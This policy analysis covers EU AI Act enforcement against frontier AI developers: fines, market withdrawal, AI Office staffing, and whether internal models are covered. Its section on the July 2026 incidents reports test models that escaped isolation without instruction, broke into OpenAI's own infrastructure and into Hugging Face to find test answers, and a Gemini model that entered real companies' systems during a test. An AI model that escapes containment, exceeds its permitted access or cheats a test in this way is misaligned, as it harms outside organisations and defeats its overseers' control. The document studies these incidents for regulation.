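Past digital cases suggest that enforcement could take years. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began applying to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. X received its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025, two years after the case began. Competition cases can last much longer. The Commission opened its case about Google's shopping service in November 2010 and fined the company €2.4 billion in June 2017. Google lost its final appeal in September 2024.

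An AI Act case could take less than 14 years, because the Commission would not have to analyse a whole market. It could prove within months that a company had refused to hand over a document. A dispute about whether a risk assessment was good enough would take longer, because both sides would bring technical experts and there is no earlier case to follow. Two to three years to a decision, and several more in court, seems a reasonable guess.

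The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Developers replace their leading models far more often than that, so by the time a court confirmed a fine, the model would probably be several generations old. The fine might discourage the next breach, but it would come too late to reduce the risk from that model. Market measures can take effect sooner, because an appeal to the EU courts does not automatically suspend a Commission decision. The company would have to persuade a judge to suspend it.

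### Is the fine enough, or is withdrawal the real sanction?

The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, is about 11 days of sales. A company that expected a safety delay to cost more than that would gain by skipping the delay, even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine. In practice the fine would be uncertain, and a one-in-five chance of the maximum would reduce the expected cost to about two days of sales, payable years later. The maximum is also lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act and the 4% in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

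This calculation leaves out the other ways an investigation can hurt a developer. A case takes up managers' time and may worry customers and investors. Christoph argues that platforms began to take the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings, before it had fined anyone. He offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible. If he is right, frequent, visible use of the smaller powers may influence developers more than a rare large fine.

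Withdrawal could cost a company much more than a fine. If a company makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, losing all of them for about six weeks would cost as much as the maximum fine, and the losses would continue until the Commission was satisfied. Withdrawing one model would cost less if customers could switch to another of the company's models, but some would switch to a competitor.

Removing a model from the market would also hurt Europeans, because businesses and public services that had built on it would lose it, perhaps at short notice. The companies know this, so the threat becomes less believable the longer a model has been on the market. Foreign governments may also retaliate. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026 under a different law.

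Withdrawal also gives incomplete protection. It cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and someone outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European hospital. It works best when the risk comes from use within the EU and when it happens before many customers depend on the model.

The threat of losing the EU market is probably the stronger sanction for a large developer, while the fine is better suited to missing documents and refusals to cooperate. The Commission can also stop short of a complete ban, because Article 93 lets it "restrict" a model. That could mean limiting the model to vetted customers or withholding its most dangerous functions until the company fixes the problem. A restriction would harm European users less than a ban, so a developer would have more reason to believe that the Commission would impose it.

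## What has enforcement achieved so far, and with what staff?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. By 6 December 2026 it had not announced a model evaluation, a formal proceeding or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. It is reportedly preparing its first investigations, into OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office has 145 staff, and about half of them work on safety or compliance.

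### The year before the powers began

Between August 2025 and August 2026, model providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision during that year as "very cooperative". He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he saw it from their side.

The Commission had planned to rely on the Scientific Panel in the meantime. It believed the AI Office could act on the Panel's alerts from August 2025, even with few formal tools, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the Commission did not announce the Panel's members until 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, European Commission, 2026), so there was no Panel to send alerts for ten of the twelve months.

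Companies also fell short on one of the simpler duties, publishing a summary of their training data, which anyone can check on a company's website. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many had published only cursory information or none at all. Some may have had a lawful excuse, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, a year of friendly contact had not secured full compliance.

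### The talks over Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. The Commission could ask for access but could not yet demand it. In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI was "proactively offering to give access", according to a news report carried by KFGO, a US radio station. He contrasted this with Anthropic, saying talks with the company were going well but it was too early to speculate about whether they would lead to access.

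According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access by June. ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity but does not supervise model providers. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access, meaning agreed terms on which outsiders can examine such models.

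A wait of about two months is long for a model of this kind. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, warned in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can produce working cyberattacks "in just minutes or hours". She told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office had its full powers in August.

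The Mythos talks are good evidence that dialogue works poorly when a company can decline. They are weaker evidence against dialogue since August, because companies now know that the Commission can insist. That power may not cover a model that a company shares with only a few organisations if the company has not placed it on the EU market.

### Who told the Commission about the July incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that Brussels had learned of the OpenAI incident "from a corporate blog".

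Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. One official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies would also send more information, and the Commission would consider whether to follow up formally.

The two accounts are compatible if Benifei was speaking for Parliament or the public. The Commission could have received a confidential notice without telling MEPs, and its officials were better placed to know what it had received. The public timeline leaves some doubt about how early that notice came, though. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,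 companies say*. OpenAI could therefore have told the Commission after the attack became public but before its own role did.

According to Foo, the officials gave no date for either notice. Without dates, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies reported "without undue delay", or within the Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, if those rules applied.

### The first formal requests

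The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler), three weeks after its powers began. The date fits Virkkunen's statement, in an interview Euractiv published two days later, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. A Commission spokesman said the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

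Most of the recipients probably got questions only about the duties that apply to every provider. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Separately, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
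- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen said that the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. This gives companies a reason to cooperate early. But some frontier developers may have answered the same questions informally, and it is less clear that the Commission could fine them for a misleading informal answer.

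The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler remarks that they were less simple than that. They showed that the AI Office expected providers to have already worked out whether their models fell under the rules, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. "Simple" probably refers to the first step of a two-step procedure. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one.

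### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission did not at first name the companies it had written to. In October, Virkkunen confirmed to the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two American companies over the July incidents.

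According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the clearest example so far of the Commission turning to its formal powers because dialogue had not produced enough.

The Scientific Panel also took up the incidents. On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that helps to improve itself, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the Panel that the requests covered, among other topics, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

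According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. If the Commission did not know the number of incidents four months after the first disclosures, incident reporting had not given it a full picture.

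*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. People familiar with the matter said proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The companies may argue that the Act's research exemption covers what happened, since both incidents occurred during testing.

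The Commission has not been slow to start by the usual standard of EU digital enforcement. Its pace is close to that under the Digital Services Act, where it opened its case against X after about four months. But OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra since the July incident, which involved an earlier flagship model.

### How many people do this work?

Published staff counts for the AI Office's safety unit range from 36 to just over 40, depending on the source and month. The most detailed figures come from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). At the end of July 2026, the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the 2027 EU budget.

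The table compares these figures with what critics have asked for and with those of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. Pour Demain is one of the non-profits behind the November open letter.

| Body or proposal | Staff |
|---|---|
| AI Office, safety and compliance teams together (July 2026) | 72 |
| The same teams if they received all 38 proposed posts | 110 |
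| Pour Demain's proposal for supervisory staff by 2030 | At least 160 |
| MEP Axel Voss's proposal for the safety and compliance units | At least 200 |
| UK AI Security Institute (August 2025) | About 250, of whom about 90 were technical |

If about a dozen companies are frontier developers, the safety team has roughly three people for each. Those three would have to read the company's Framework and Model Reports, follow up incidents and judge evaluations across four kinds of catastrophic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models, so it can do more than its headcount suggests. But the Office's staff still have to choose the experts, understand their results and defend the conclusions against a company's lawyers.

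The comparison with the UK needs some care, because the British institute has no law to enforce and can give all its attention to research and testing. It also started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU has fewer staff than the UK, even though it has to check whether companies follow binding rules.

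The AI Office struggles to recruit technical staff because of its pay, nationality constraints and slow hiring. Transformer reported in 2025 that the office was advertising posts at about $55,000 to $120,000 a year. These are good salaries by most standards, and EU staff pay little tax, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. The UK AI Security Institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025.

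Senior posts were slow to fill too. When Transformer published its article, the Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The Office has since appointed an adviser to support model testing and evaluation. It had already hired well-qualified people for the safety unit, including from Google and the UK institute. Low pay therefore does not rule out good staff, but it probably limits how many the Office can attract and keep.

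In May 2026, five MEPs from several political groups, including Voss and Benifei, wrote to the Commission that the Office's growth "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". The extra 38 posts would help, but the Office now also has to oversee products such as ChatGPT, so some of the new staff may supervise chatbots.

### Should the Commission use the powers it has more forcefully?

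Many critics want the Commission to start by using the existing law in full, which is the quickest option for stricter oversight because it needs no new legislation. In a July 2026 letter, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus its few staff on the developers of the most capable models, and to examine biological and loss-of-control risks without waiting for an accident.

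The November open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain went further. Its signatories included the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they asked EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argued that the danger had grown sharply in 2026, citing both the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos and loss-of-control incidents that had affected European IT systems. They also argued that their proposals would benefit European companies.

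The Commission prefers to begin with dialogue. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and Virkkunen has described the Commission's response to AI-enabled cyberattacks as "immediate", pointing to its contacts with providers, industry and member states. This approach has some merit. Companies know far more about their models than officials do, and they may share problems sooner with a regulator that does not punish every disclosure. By the Commission's account, OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward before they had to face the public. A small office also cannot investigate everyone, and talking to companies costs less than taking them to court.

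But the Commission's experience supports a quicker move to formal steps when talks stall. It sent formal copyright questions to companies that had ignored informal ones, and formal safety questions to two companies whose voluntary documents were inadequate. Virkkunen said in October that competition might lead companies to release products they had not tested enough. To address that concern, the Commission needs evidence about the models themselves, and companies' descriptions of their procedures can supply only some of it.

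An evaluation would be the natural next step. The Commission does not have to question the company first, but the answers help officials decide what to test, and a company that has had a fair chance to explain itself will find it harder to challenge the evaluation in court. Once the company has replied, there is less reason to wait. Even one thorough evaluation would show other developers that the Commission is able and willing to test their claims.

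Going straight to a large fine or a withdrawal would be riskier. The Office has never defended a decision under these rules in court, and the July incidents raise the unsettled question of whether the Act covers testing. A loss in court could weaken its position with every developer. The Office could reduce this risk by starting with a clearer breach, such as a refusal to answer or a missing training summary, while it builds the technical case on safety. But its first penalties might then concern copyright paperwork, which is not the main worry of those asking for tougher enforcement.

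## Do the rules reach models that are never released?

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission holds that a frontier developer's duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with training. But those duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research before they are placed on the market. The question became practical in July 2026, when a model that OpenAI had never planned to release broke into another company's systems.

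### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. It had meant to isolate the models from the internet. Without being told to, they gained access to it, compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

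Some details of the incident affect how the law applies:

- An internal research model did most of the damage. A week after disclosing its part in the incident, OpenAI (2026) described this model as a prototype "never intended for public release" and reported that it had deactivated it.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.
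- The trouble began before the test. Agents had already gained internet access without permission in May, while OpenAI was training new research models.
- The models harmed outsiders. They obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and used accounts on four other online services.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

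### Why unreleased models matter

A company's best model is often one the public cannot use yet. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

Internal models can also be riskier to run. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their own staff versions that comply with any request, because they trust employees more than anonymous customers. An internal model may also have permission to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Users, researchers and journalists may notice if a public model misbehaves, but the regulator usually depends on the company to report it when an internal model does.

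Researchers worry most about the use of unreleased models for AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. If models do much of the design work for their successors, progress could accelerate and people might lose the ability to check the results. Kwon and Casper add that a company's internal choices determine which models the public gets later, and when.

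Companies never release some of their internal models. OpenAI reported that in May and June 2026 it began training several research models that it did not intend to release, including the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. If companies never released their most capable models, the Act would apply least clearly to those models.

### Four routes into the Act

Article 2(1) sets out whom the Act covers. It does not mention internal deployment, but Pistillo finds four ways to read it that would bring internal use into scope:

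1. **The company's own use.** A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use, including for its "own use in the Union". A developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent would be doing this.
2. **Commercial use.** Placing a system on the market includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity". The EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, so the AI Act might too.
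3. **Users in the EU.** The Act covers deployers (those who use an AI system under their own authority) if they are in the EU, wherever the system comes from. That could include a foreign developer's European staff.
4. **Output used in the EU.** The Act also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. A team in California might run an internal research system and send its results to colleagues in Paris.

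The first route is the most convincing because the Act's definition includes the words "own use". The second would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, as Pistillo acknowledges. The third has limited value for frontier AI because it makes the company a deployer, and the duties in Chapter V apply to providers.

A larger problem is that all four routes concern AI systems, while a frontier developer's special duties concern models. Article 2(1) covers a model's provider only when the provider places the model on the market, and it does not mention putting models into service.

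### Can an internal model count as being on the market?

Pistillo extends the argument from AI systems to models using recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls this a "legal fiction" because the law treats the model as on the market even if the company never offers it separately.

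Companies nearly always build a model into a system before using it for serious work, because a model on its own cannot open files, run code or start an experiment. So by Pistillo's argument, a company that gives its staff an internal research agent has put a system into service, and the model inside it becomes subject to Chapter V.

However, recital 97 also contains an exception. The duties for models should not apply if a company uses its own model only in "purely internal processes", as long as these do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service it offers others. The law firm Weil concludes from this that a model used only internally is generally outside the Act. According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines give internal use as an example of placing a model on the market if the processes are essential to a product or service, or affect the rights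 of people in the EU.

The recital's next sentence supports Pistillo, because it provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. That could mean frontier developers cannot use the exception for internal processes. A company could reply that no obligation is relevant until it has placed a model on the market.

A court might also give the recital little weight, because recitals can clarify an EU law but cannot override its articles. This weakens both sides' arguments, but Pistillo's more, since only the recital links systems to models, while Article 2 itself limits the rules to models on the market.

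Pistillo replies that the narrower reading produces an odd result, because the Act would cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but exempt one built on the most capable general-purpose model. This is a good reason to think lawmakers would not have wanted the exemption had they considered it. It is less clear that a court could correct the omission for them.

It is also unclear what "in the Union" means for internal use, and many frontier developers do most of their research outside the EU. A company could keep an internal model away from its European staff, which would remove the basis for the first route. The fourth route might still apply if European staff used the model's output, but it covers only AI systems, not models.

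### The exemptions for testing and research

Even if internal use can bring a model into scope, two exemptions might take it out again.

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. If putting into service includes internal use, the exemption ends when the company's staff begin using the model for their work; otherwise, it could last as long as the model remains unreleased.

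The article makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The exception probably does not apply to OpenAI's test, even though the model attacked real companies, because OpenAI had meant the test to stay isolated.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company developed them and put them into service. A company might argue that this covers a model it uses only for AI research. Pistillo disagrees, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and improving the next commercial model looks product-oriented.

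The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop a product or scale up its production falls into a different category. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a large model that writes code for its successor.

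The chemicals analogy is useful but far from decisive. EU privacy law, which Pistillo also mentions, interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, and a company would prefer that comparison. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, accepts that the Commission might adopt a wider definition that includes very large projects.

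The summary presents the provisions as a sequence. Article 2(8) excludes work on a model before anyone uses it, inside or outside the company. The Act applies once the company puts a system containing the model into use. Article 2(6) then exempts the few models that serve only scientific research. Courts generally prefer readings like this one, which give each article an effect. This reading also explains why Article 2(6) refers to models that a company has "put into service", since there would be less need to exempt them if internal use never brought them under the Act.

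The sequence leaves open when development ends and use begins. Staff may start using a model while engineers are still training it, and an internal model can keep changing for months without a clear release.

### What the Commission has said

The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code of Practice also covers development before release.

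These statements establish when the duties apply, but not whether they apply to every model. Pistillo points out that a provider's duties before release are a separate question from whether the rules cover models it never releases. A company that sells a model in the EU can hardly claim that it had no duty to manage risks while training it, but it can still claim that another model, which it never sold, had no provider in the legal sense.

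The Commission seems willing to apply the rules to testing. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has since sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, but no court has considered whether its approach is correct.

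Outside lawyers are divided. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume the Act does not cover their internal models, and considers the question especially important if AI starts to create its own successors. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not yet agreed how the AI Office could use its powers before a company releases a model. He described the Act as product legislation, which is awkward to apply to a product that has never gone on sale but has still affected real systems.

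### How the readings apply to three models

The easiest case is **a model that the company later sells in the EU**. The company must have assessed the model's risks during development, and the AI Office can ask for the evidence once the model is on the market. The disagreement is over when the Office can first act. If its powers cover internal use, it could act during the months when only staff have the model. Otherwise it may have to wait for the release, by which time any harm from internal use will already have happened.

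On Pistillo's reading, the Act covers **a model that the company uses only to build its successor**, because the company uses it in an internal system and the research is aimed at a product. On Weil's reading, coverage depends on whether the work is "essential for providing a product or service". The Commission could argue that the successor would not exist without the internal model. The company could answer that its customers use a different model and would not notice if the internal one disappeared.

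The Commission's argument seems closer to the purpose of the Act, but the company would have a fair chance in court, especially if it kept the model outside Europe. The AI Office might well know about such a model from the development plans in the company's Model Reports. It could then be aware of a dangerous internal model but unsure whether it can demand a risk assessment.

The company has the strongest case for exemption when a model harms an outsider during a test. The prototype may never have been in use, in which case the exemption in Article 2(8) applies even on Pistillo's reading. The Commission would have to show that staff were already using the prototype for other work, or that the test itself counted as putting a system into service, and neither is obvious.

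The July incident gives the Commission an easier case because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI sells that model in the EU, so it clearly has duties for it, such as incident reporting. If only the prototype had been involved, the Commission would not have had this second basis for a case.

Even if the Act covers an internal model, the Commission's strongest sanction, taking a model off the market, is of little use because the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and is using a different one, as OpenAI did with its prototype. The Commission would have to rely on fines and on demands for better safeguards.

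### How California and New York treat internal use

Some American laws address internal deployment directly. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper compare SB 53 with the EU rules, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026.

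| Law or bill | Coverage of internal use | What the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Depends on interpretation | The company's safety framework and incident reports; a full Model Report when it places a model on the market |
| California, SB 53 | Explicit | Quarterly summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Explicit | Quarterly summaries on internal use; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers |
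| Proposed US federal law | No enforcement unless the company releases the system | Code, data and model weights on request |

The two state laws leave less room to argue that internal models are exempt, although Kwon and Casper criticise them for not defining terms such as "extensively". The laws' main weakness is that companies send confidential summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law includes an independent way to check them. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, so if the Act does cover internal models, the Commission's powers over them are considerably stronger than the states'.

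No law in the comparison deals well with models that keep changing. An internal model has no customers who need a stable version, so staff can retrain it or connect it to new tools at any time. Under the Code, signatories must reassess a model after a material change, but they largely decide which changes are material.

### How to close the gap

The Commission could start by revising its guidelines to define scientific research, explain when a test becomes use, and state that using a frontier model to develop commercial models is essential to providing a product. This needs no new law and would make it harder for a company to claim that it had misunderstood the rules. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission cannot use them to remove an exemption in the Act.

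In a revised, more detailed Code of Practice, signatories might agree to finish a risk assessment before giving a model to large numbers of staff or letting it work on its own successor. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed a safety problem. That would be directly relevant to the July incident. But the Code would still depend on companies agreeing to it, and a signatory could object that its new commitments went beyond the Act.

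Only an amendment could settle the question, and Parliament and the Council would have to approve it. The simplest change would be to apply the duties in Chapter V whenever a developer puts a frontier model into service, including for internal use. This would cover the model that builds its successor, but the duties might have begun too late for the July incident, which started in training and testing. To cover that incident, some duties would have to begin with the training run.

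Illinois's AI safety law lists development as a trigger, but its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary.

An amendment would also need a link to the EU, since much of the training happens elsewhere. It could attach the duties to the company, as California does. A developer that sells any frontier model in the EU would then have to meet certain duties for all its models of similar capability, including those it does not release. A company that sold nothing in the EU would still not be covered.

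The main objection is that regulating research would burden a lot of harmless work. Developers train many experimental models, most of which they soon discard, and a full report on each would take time at the company and at the AI Office. Regulation could also harm safety research, which sometimes requires a model with its safeguards removed. If a failed test could lead to a fine, a company might run fewer tests, or easier ones.

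These are good reasons to keep the new duties narrow. The MEP Brando Benifei told Soares that he wanted clearer rules to discourage irresponsible companies and did not want to ban research. An amendment could keep the exemption for scientific research and apply only to models near the frontier. While a model is still in training or testing, it could require developers to contain the model securely, monitor it and report promptly if it gets out. The full risk assessment could wait until staff start to use the model. Most experiments would be too small to be covered. For the rest, the added cost should be modest, because a company running a model that can break into other companies' systems needs to contain and monitor it anyway.

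## How does the Act decide which models count, and does its test still work?

The Act's main test is training compute. If a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, the law presumes that it belongs in the top tier, and its developer has the heavier duties unless the Commission agrees to an exception. Lawmakers chose that threshold in 2023. It still covers the largest models, but it also covers a growing number that are well behind the frontier and can miss small models that learned from larger ones.

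### How a model enters the top tier

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is in the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate any model it finds to have equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should estimate total compute before the main training run begins, since they plan large runs in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) judge that a developer has a reliable estimate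 a few days to two weeks before training. Training then typically lasts two to six months, so the AI Office can learn that a frontier model is coming long before anyone can test it.

The company can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, so a dangerous model with good filters stays in the top tier. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

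The most promising argument for an exception is probably that the model is not close to the frontier. The threshold for notification is fixed, but the standard for this argument moves, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. This works as long as exceptions are rare. If most models above the threshold were well behind the frontier, the AI Office would have to consider the same argument repeatedly.

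For designation, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
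- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of top-tier models while protecting trade secrets.

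Designation matters most for efficient models. Suppose a company trains a model that matches the frontier with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Article 51 classifies models by capability, so the company may already have the top-tier duties. But the guidelines currently treat compute as the only trigger for notification, apart from large modifications of a top-tier model. The company would not have to report its model, so the AI Office would have to find it independently.

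### How to calculate training compute

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and then about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

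| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

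The trillion-parameter model has the lowest total because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only those. They also checked the simple formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where it gave 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below a more detailed calculation.

A company can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of it, would take about 52 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%, which only matters for models near the threshold.

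The total must include the first long training run, later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the company throws away. Companies can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model used as a teacher.

### The lower mark, and companies that modify models

A model can count as posing systemic risk only if it is general-purpose. The guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and the model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick notes that the consultation draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits. A model that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather is not covered, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

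Many more models exceed this lower threshold. The Stack reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that may exceed it.

A company that adapts a model trained by another becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The adapted model would then automatically be in the top tier, and the company would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks. If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For this model, a company that knows the original compute can therefore do more than three times as much retraining as one that cannot estimate it before the duties apply.

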